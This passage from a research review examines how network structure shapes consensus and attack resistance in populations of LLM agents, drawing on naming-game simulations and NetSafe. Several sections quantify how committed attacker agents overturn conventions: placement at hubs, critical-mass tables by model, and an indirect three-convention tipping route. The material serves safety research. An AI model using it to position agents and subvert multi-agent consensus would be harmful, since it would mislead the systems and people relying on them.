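Lu and colleagues also simulated 100 agents that follow fixed rules, without language models. When agents met in pairs, a norm held by 5% of them at the start spread to 91% of the group. When they met in threes, it reached only 2% from the same start, but 97% when 15% held it at the start. They attribute the difference between pairs and threes to group structure, but the adoption rule also changed. In a pair, an adopter had a small chance of converting the other agent, while in a group of three, an agent adopted the norm only if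 both of the others already had. An experiment that used the same rule in both conditions would show how much of the effect comes from grouping.

### Speed and final outcome

A score taken only at the end can hide differences in speed between graphs, as with the spread of a blocking prompt. Suppose two groups earn 50 points per round until they find the best solution and 100 per round afterwards. If one group earns 100 from round 5 and the other from round 8, both score 100 in round 15, but their averages over the 15 rounds are 87 and 77.

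He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026), in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, studied this kind of search with 16 agents, far fewer than 100. Over 15 rounds, each agent picked points on a 101 by 101 grid, learned their payoffs, and saw its neighbours' choices and payoffs. The design has the same strength as the 19-link comparison, because each agent had three links in all eight graphs. Mean path length ranged from 2.20, the shortest possible, to 3.87.

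Groups with shorter paths earned more in total, but only when the prompt told agents to make their first choice at random. Without that instruction, the agents tended to start at the centre of the grid, so at first they had little to learn from each other, even over shorter paths. The one-sentence instruction raised the average payoff by more than three times the estimated difference across the eight graphs.

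He and colleagues used total payoff as their main measure because the differences between graphs shrink by the last round. The agents have gathered around the same places by the middle of the game, so the groups with longer paths have time to catch up. As in the 100-agent networks, clustering changes along with path length, so the benefit may not come from path length alone.

Which measure matters for safety depends on when an error causes harm. If agents act in every round, for example by sending payments, a graph that delays a false claim prevents some damage even if every agent eventually believes the claim. If the agents only produce one report at the end, the delay helps only if they finish before the claim arrives. NetSafe scored the final turn, which is closer to the second case, but it stopped while accuracy was still falling.

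### From cooperation to attack

Cooperation tests put an upper limit on how fast an attack can spread, because a false claim crosses links no faster than a true one. If distant agents can't exchange information within the available rounds, a distant attacker can't reach them in that time either. But other results from the search game may not apply to false factual claims. An agent that copies a neighbour's point in the game learns its real payoff in the next round, which quickly exposes a bad suggestion, while an agent that accepts a false factual claim may never get such a correction.

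High agreement can also mean low safety. If the 20 "No" agents in the complete graph had been attackers with a false answer, the failure to reach consensus would have been good for safety, provided that most of the other 80 kept their answer. In the runs with a "Yes" minority, the minority disappeared from all ten networks within about five rounds. If those 20 agents had been the only ones with the right answer, every network would have lost it, and the networks that reached consensus fastest would have lost it soonest.

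The measured responses still give some indication of where an attack would succeed. Suppose the attackers always answer "No", and an honest "Yes" agent switches when at least 55% of its neighbours disagree. In the graph with the highest clustering, 11 attackers in one group of 20 make up 58% of what each of the other nine members reads, so all nine would probably switch. In a complete graph, 11 attackers make up only 11% of what each honest agent reads, so nobody would switch. It would take 55 attackers to make any honest agent switch there, but all 45 honest agents would then switch together.

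This calculation relies on a threshold measured with ten peers and one old model. Even below the threshold, an agent sometimes switches, and these switches could add up over many rounds. The calculation also assumes that attackers influence other agents only through their numbers. An attacker that writes persuasive arguments might need far fewer allies, and none of these experiments with 100 agents included such an attacker.

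## Simulated populations of 1,000 to 100,000 agents

The experiments with about 100 agents mostly used one network size and had no attacker. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) compares four networks at four sizes, from 1,000 to 100,000 agents, and adds attackers at one of those sizes. It simulates agents using stored response probabilities from four models, because running so many live language models would have cost too much. The agents only had to agree on a word, which is a much simpler task than NetSafe's.

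### The naming game and stored responses

Researchers use the naming game to study how groups settle on shared conventions, such as what to call an object. In this version, two agents meet and each chooses one of two words, such as "tall" or "short", without seeing the other's choice. Neither word is correct. Both agents gain 100 points if their choices match and lose 50 if they differ. Each agent remembers its last five meetings and bases its next choice on them. The instructions do not mention a wider group, and agents get no reward for group-wide agreement.

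The response probabilities come from Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, who studied Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4. They wrote a prompt for every possible memory and recorded the scores that the model assigned to the two words as its next output. If words A and B have scores w_A and w_B, the agent chooses A with probability

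P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w_A − w_B)/T)).

T is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is. Flint and colleagues set it to 0.5, so a word whose score is higher by 1 has an 88% chance of being chosen.

This works because the number of possible memories is small. Each of the two agents in a meeting can choose either word, so a meeting has four possible outcomes. That gives 4⁵ = 1,024 possible memories of five meetings, and adding the shorter memories from the start of a run brings the total to 1,365. Once a table holds a probability for each of them, a simulated agent only has to look up its current memory. A round has as many meetings as agents, and each meeting involves two agents, so one round with 100,000 live agents would take 200,000 model calls.

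An earlier preprint, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), describes how the researchers checked the tables. For Phi-4 with one word pair and a memory of three meetings, they compared the stored probabilities with 1,000 live answers for each of 64 memories. Four of the 64 differed significantly at the 5% level, and chance alone would produce about three. They also compared live and simulated groups for three combinations of model and word pair, and the live groups favoured each word about as often as the simulated groups did.

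These checks are good evidence that the tables reproduce how the models play this game. The live groups all had complete graphs and no attackers, but the prompts never mention the network, so the same table should work on any graph. Small errors in a table could still matter when a population is close to tipping from one word to the other.

### Group size on a complete graph

Flint and colleagues kept the graph complete and varied only the number of agents. As the group grew, one word won more often, until it won every time. When GPT-4o agents chose between "African" and "White", "African" won 60% of runs with three agents, 72% with ten, 98% with 100 and essentially all with 1,000.

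A few early matches can decide the result in a small group, but in a large group these chance effects average out and small preferences in the model's responses decide it. The group size at which the result became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

Adding agents can even change which word the group favours. A single Llama agent prefers "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favour "gay". A test of one model on one graph could therefore give the wrong answer for a larger group, even if the choice of graph had no effect.

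### Four networks

Passaro and colleagues used the same 11 word pairs and four models on a complete graph and on three random networks in which every agent has at least four links. The table describes the networks at 10,000 agents.

| Network | Links per agent | Mean degree |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 9,999 | 9,999 |
| Strongly uneven | 4 to 100; half of the agents have 4 or 5 | 8.64 |
| Mildly uneven | At least 4; 84% of the agents have 4 or 5 | 4.76 |
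| Four-link | 4 | 4 |

The simulations used populations of 1,000, 5,000, 10,000 and 100,000 agents, with 1,000 runs per condition at the three smaller sizes and 300 at the largest. In the main runs, the computer picked a random link and the two agents at its ends met. An agent with 100 links therefore took part in 25 times as many meetings as an agent with four.

Agents in the complete graph can meet anyone, but they still meet one agent at a time, so more links give them more varied partners without giving them more to read. Distances in the sparse networks are also short. In the network of 10,000 agents with four links each, two agents are typically about eight links apart, compared with an average of over 3,000 in a chain of the same size.

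### How fast populations agree

With QwQ, GPT-4o and Phi-4, agents usually agreed fastest on the complete graph, followed by the strongly uneven, mildly uneven and four-link networks. This order held at all four sizes, and also when the computer picked a random agent first and then one of its neighbours, a rule that gives well-connected agents a smaller advantage.

Passaro and colleagues used Kendall's W to measure how consistently the 11 word pairs ranked the networks by speed. W is 1 if every pair gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings have nothing in common. It was between 0.93 and 0.99 for QwQ and GPT-4o, and 0.81 for Phi-4. The ranking thus held across a hundredfold increase in population, but a ranking by speed gives little information about safety.

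Llama's results departed from the order on eight word pairs. On two, the complete graph was fastest and the other networks did not clearly differ. On three, the network had no clear effect, and on the other three, the order was reversed.

Adding a few links per agent removes most of the delay in sparse networks. Passaro and colleagues varied the number of links per agent in a population of 10,000. With four links each, QwQ agents took between 1.3 and 12.2 times as long to agree as on the complete graph, depending on the word pair. Across all word pairs, the ratio was at most 1.8 with 16 links and at most 1.05 with 256 links, which connect each agent to less than 3% of the population.

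Repeated meetings between the same neighbours seem to cause the delay. Neighbours can settle on one word while the rest of the population moves towards the other. To test this, Passaro and colleagues reshuffled every agent's partners before each meeting but kept its number of links the same. On the strongly uneven network, reshuffling cut the typical time to agreement by 14% and the time in the ten slowest cases by 45%. With reshuffling, the equations for the four-link network become identical to those for the complete graph.

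### When the network changes the result

In 40 of the 44 combinations of model and word pair, every run ended in agreement and the same word won most runs on every network and at every size. The exceptions were two GPT-4o pairs and two Llama pairs.

For the GPT-4o pair "she" and "he", the winner depended on the network. On the complete graph, "she" won 95% of runs with 1,000 agents and every run in larger populations. On the four-link network, "he" won 71% of runs with 1,000 agents, 95% with 10,000 and 100% with 100,000. On both networks, the word that won most runs with 1,000 agents won even more often in larger populations.

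The other GPT-4o pair showed a similar split. "Tall" won at least 99.5% of runs on the complete graph, while "short" won at least 94.5% on the four-link network and 54% to 88% on the mildly uneven one. Passaro and colleagues report that this reversal also grew with population size, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

For the Llama pair "young" and "old", the network determined whether large populations agreed at all. Populations of 100 agents took an average of 38 rounds to agree on the four-link network and 187 on the complete graph. With 200 agents, the averages were 51 and 2,160. From 1,000 agents up, populations on the complete graph never agreed, even after 100,000 rounds, while those on the four-link network always did, in a median of 64 to 79 rounds.

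When Passaro and colleagues reshuffled the partners, the agents on the four-link network also failed to agree on the pair "young" and "old", so agreement on this pair required keeping the same neighbours. Keeping the same neighbours was not enough for the other exceptional pair, "more" and "less". At 1,000 agents, only 10% of runs with that pair reached agreement on the four-link network, and in larger populations none did on any network.

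### Overturning an established convention

The attack test used 10,000 agents that had already agreed on a word. Each normal agent started with a memory of five successful meetings using that word. Passaro and colleagues then replaced some agents with committed ones, which always chose the other word. Committed agents give no reasons and make no false factual claims, so they influence others only by repeating their choice.

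The critical mass is the smallest share of committed agents that overturns the convention in at least half of the runs. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024) cites theoretical estimates of 10% to 40%. Passaro and colleagues ran each setting 200 times and tested both directions for every word pair, because a model that switches easily from one word to another may not switch back as easily.

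Under this measure, a partial change counts as a failed attack. If committed agents permanently win over a third of the population but the rest keep the original word, the convention counts as having survived. A measure based on the average agent, like joint accuracy in NetSafe, would show substantial damage.

### Committed agents at hubs

On the two uneven networks, Passaro and colleagues placed the committed agents at the hubs, at random positions, or at the positions with the fewest links. The table gives the median critical mass over all models, word pairs and directions.

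| Position of committed agents | Strongly uneven | Mildly uneven |
|---|---|---|
| Hubs | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Random | 16.0% | 12.8% |
| Fewest links | 34.9% | 15.4% |

Apart from some ties, attacks in every condition needed the fewest committed agents when these were placed at the hubs and the most when they were placed at low-degree positions. The ties came mainly from Llama, which sometimes abandoned a word after meeting so few committed agents that the test could not separate the positions. On the strongly uneven network, a typical attack needed about 260 committed agents at the hubs, 1,600 at random positions or 3,490 at low-degree positions.

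Which of the two networks is safer depends on whether attackers can choose their positions. The strongly uneven network withstands more attackers than the other if they are placed at random, but fewer if they occupy its hubs. The star showed the same trade-off in the tests with six agents.

Position seems to matter mostly because it affects how often committed agents meet others. Each link has two ends, and an agent with more link ends takes part in more meetings. Based on the degree distribution of the strongly uneven network, about 16% of all link ends belong to the best-connected 2.6% of agents, 16% to a random 16.0%, and about 17% to the least-connected 34.9%. On the mildly uneven network, the share is about 13% for all three positions. A committed group therefore seems to need a certain share of all meetings, and it can reach that share with fewer agents if they are at the hubs.

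This is only a rough rule. For one QwQ word pair ("wife" and "husband") in one direction, the critical masses on the strongly uneven network were 7.0% at the hubs, 21.8% at random positions and 39.0% at the low-degree positions. These groups held about 29%, 22% and 19% of link ends, so the hubs needed a larger share of meetings than the rule predicts.

Even so, the rule suggests that hubs might pose a greater risk in larger populations. Passaro and colleagues capped each agent's links at the square root of the population, which allows 31 links with 1,000 agents, 100 with 10,000 and 316 with 100,000. If a committed group always needed 16% of the link ends, it would have to occupy the best-connected 5% of agents in a population of 1,000, but only the best-connected 1.4% in a population of 100,000. A randomly placed group would need 16% of agents at either size, so hubs would remain the riskier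 positions, by a wider margin. This is a projection, because the attack test used only 10,000 agents.

The rule for choosing pairs also matters. If every agent started meetings equally often, hubs would take part in fewer meetings than they do when the computer picks a random link, so an attack through the hubs would probably need more agents.

### Critical mass on the four networks

Earlier theory of the naming game suggests that randomly placed committed agents would overturn agreement most easily on the four-link network, followed by the mildly uneven network, the strongly uneven network and the complete graph. The table gives the median critical mass as a percentage. "Preferred" means that the attack had to displace the word that usually wins on a complete graph. Passaro and colleagues left out cases in which the original agreement collapsed without any committed agents.

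| Model | Word displaced | Four-link | Mildly uneven | Strongly uneven | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Preferred | 12.2 | 13.4 | 15.4 | 16.6 |
| GPT-4o | Other | 5.1 | 6.4 | 9.0 | 10.2 |
| Phi-4 | Preferred | 12.8 | 14.7 | 21.1 | 28.8 |
| Phi-4 | Other | 10.2 | 12.2 | 18.6 | 26.2 |
| QwQ | Preferred | 42.2 | 37.8 | 37.1 | 43.5 |
| QwQ | Other | 7.0 | 8.3 | 14.1 | 23.0 |
| Llama | Preferred | 30.7 | 28.2 | 25.6 | 23.7 |
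| Llama | Other | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The predicted order held in five of the eight combinations: both directions for GPT-4o and Phi-4, and one direction for QwQ. With Phi-4, overturning the preferred word took 28.8% of agents on the complete graph and 12.8% on the four-link network. With Llama, the order was exactly reversed (Kendall's tau = −1), from 23.7% on the complete graph to 30.7% on the four-link network. A designer who chose the complete graph based on the Phi-4 results would have the least resistant of the four networks if the agents ran on Llama.

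The choice of words can matter more than the network. On the complete graph, switching QwQ agents between "gay" and "straight" took 99.2% committed agents in one direction but only 1.3% in the other. In 15 of the tests with Llama, the original agreement did not last even without committed agents. Averages over word pairs hide these extremes, and a real system's convention might be very easy or very hard to change.

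A network that is slow to agree can still be easy to attack. With GPT-4o and Phi-4, the four-link network was usually the slowest to agree and the easiest to overturn, while the complete graph was the fastest and the hardest to overturn. In the spread models, by contrast, slowing a message down gives a graph at least some protection.

### Why a complete graph can resist better

A likely explanation is that committed agents in a sparse network keep meeting the same neighbours. Suppose 15% of agents are committed, which is between Phi-4's critical masses for displacing the preferred word in the four-link network and in the complete graph. In the complete graph, each partner has a 15% chance of being committed, so a normal agent will have met committed agents in at least three of its last five meetings only about 3% of the time.

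In the four-link network, about 11% of agents have at least two committed neighbours by chance. An agent with exactly two has half of its meetings with them, so half the time at least three of its last five partners are committed. If it switches, it puts the same pressure on its other neighbours, and a local group can form and grow. In the complete graph, an agent that has switched will soon meet mostly agents that still use the original word.

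Fixed neighbours can also protect agents, because 52% of agents in the four-link network have no committed neighbour. These agents keep hearing the original word until the other word reaches a neighbour. The balance between these effects depends on how a model responds to a mixed memory, which might explain the reversed order for Llama. Repeating the attack test with reshuffled partners would show directly how much fixed neighbours matter, but Passaro and colleagues did not do this.

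### Why NetSafe favours sparse graphs

NetSafe concluded that less connected graphs are safer, but in most of these simulations the complete graph was the most resistant. NetSafe's growth test kept one attacker as the group grew, while the critical mass here is a share of the population. One committed agent among 10,000 is 0.01% of the population, far too few to overturn most conventions on any of the four networks, so a test with a single attacker would have shown little difference between them. Because a fixed share rules out dilution, the complete graph's advantage here must have another cause.

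NetSafe's main test had one attacker among six agents, or 17%. If 17% of a large Phi-4 population always chose the other word, the typical four-link network would switch and the typical complete graph would not. The equivalent GPT-4o networks would all switch, though the complete graph would be very close to its threshold.

The agents' starting positions also differ. NetSafe's normal agents answer a factual question independently, and a few start out wrong. In the naming game, all normal agents start with the same word and remember only successes with it. An agent there earns points when it changes its word to match a committed partner, whereas a NetSafe agent that accepts the attacker's answer makes a mistake.

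The naming game also differs from NetSafe in how many messages an agent reads. In NetSafe's complete graph, an agent reads messages from all its neighbours in every round, whereas an agent in the naming game has one partner at a time and remembers five meetings, however many links it has. The simulations do not test whether an agent can resist a false claim after reading hundreds of honest answers, or whether it can handle a prompt that long.

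NetSafe's ten-turn limit also makes the chain look safer. Passaro and colleagues ran their simulations for much longer, so an attack that spread slowly could still succeed.

### Sizes, words and graphs without a test

The speed rankings cover four population sizes, but the critical-mass rankings cover only one. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied complete graphs in *Indirect tipping* and found that critical mass could rise or fall as a population grew, depending on the model and the words, before settling at a stable value. They used Phi-4 and three models that Passaro and colleagues did not, and gave agents a memory of three meetings.

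The critical mass on the complete graph may already be stable at 10,000 agents, but the four networks may stabilize at different sizes. Two networks with similar critical masses could therefore swap places in the ranking between 1,000 and 10,000 agents, or between 10,000 and 100,000. The large gap with Phi-4 is less likely to disappear, but it has also been measured only once.

Testing a convention with only two words may make it look safer than it is. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint and colleagues also let agents choose among three conventions. In one Qwen population, a direct attack needed 17% committed agents, but a group of 14% succeeded by briefly promoting a third convention before switching to its real target. The original convention survived if the group switched too early, and the population settled on the third one if it switched too late. This indirect route was available in fewer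 than one in five transitions, but a test with two words cannot detect it.

Memory length can change which networks settle faster. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, had 16 live Gemini 2.0 Flash agents play the naming game with ten letters. Every agent had three links, and the networks either had short paths or divided the agents into closer local groups. With a memory of two meetings, the short-path networks settled after 419 meetings on average and the grouped networks after 926. With a memory of ten, the grouped networks settled first, after 190 meetings, compared with 615 for the short-path networks.

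Agents did not always agree fully after settling, and the networks with local groups kept more competing letters at every memory length. Passaro and colleagues used a memory of five throughout, so their ranking might also change with a longer or shorter memory. Agents in real systems often keep far more than five short records, and their messages contain reasons as well as choices.

The four models date from 2024 and early 2025, and each population contained copies of only one of them. The prompts required the model to state its chosen word before any explanation, so the researchers could read the probabilities directly. Newer models often reason at length before answering and could respond differently to the same memory. Llama's reversals show how much results can depend on the model, even among models of similar age.

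The simulations did not include a chain, a star or a tree. In a star, the hub is every leaf's only partner, so a single committed agent there could overturn most conventions at any network size. A chain is harder to predict because its agents have only two neighbours and the distances between agents are far longer than in any of the simulated networks. Passaro and colleagues note that in an earlier experiment with people, well-mixed groups developed a shared convention but groups on a one-dimensional lattice, the tested network closest to a chain, did not. The human groups also failed on random networks with four links per person, where most of the simulated populations succeeded, so the lattice result may not carry over to language models on a chain.
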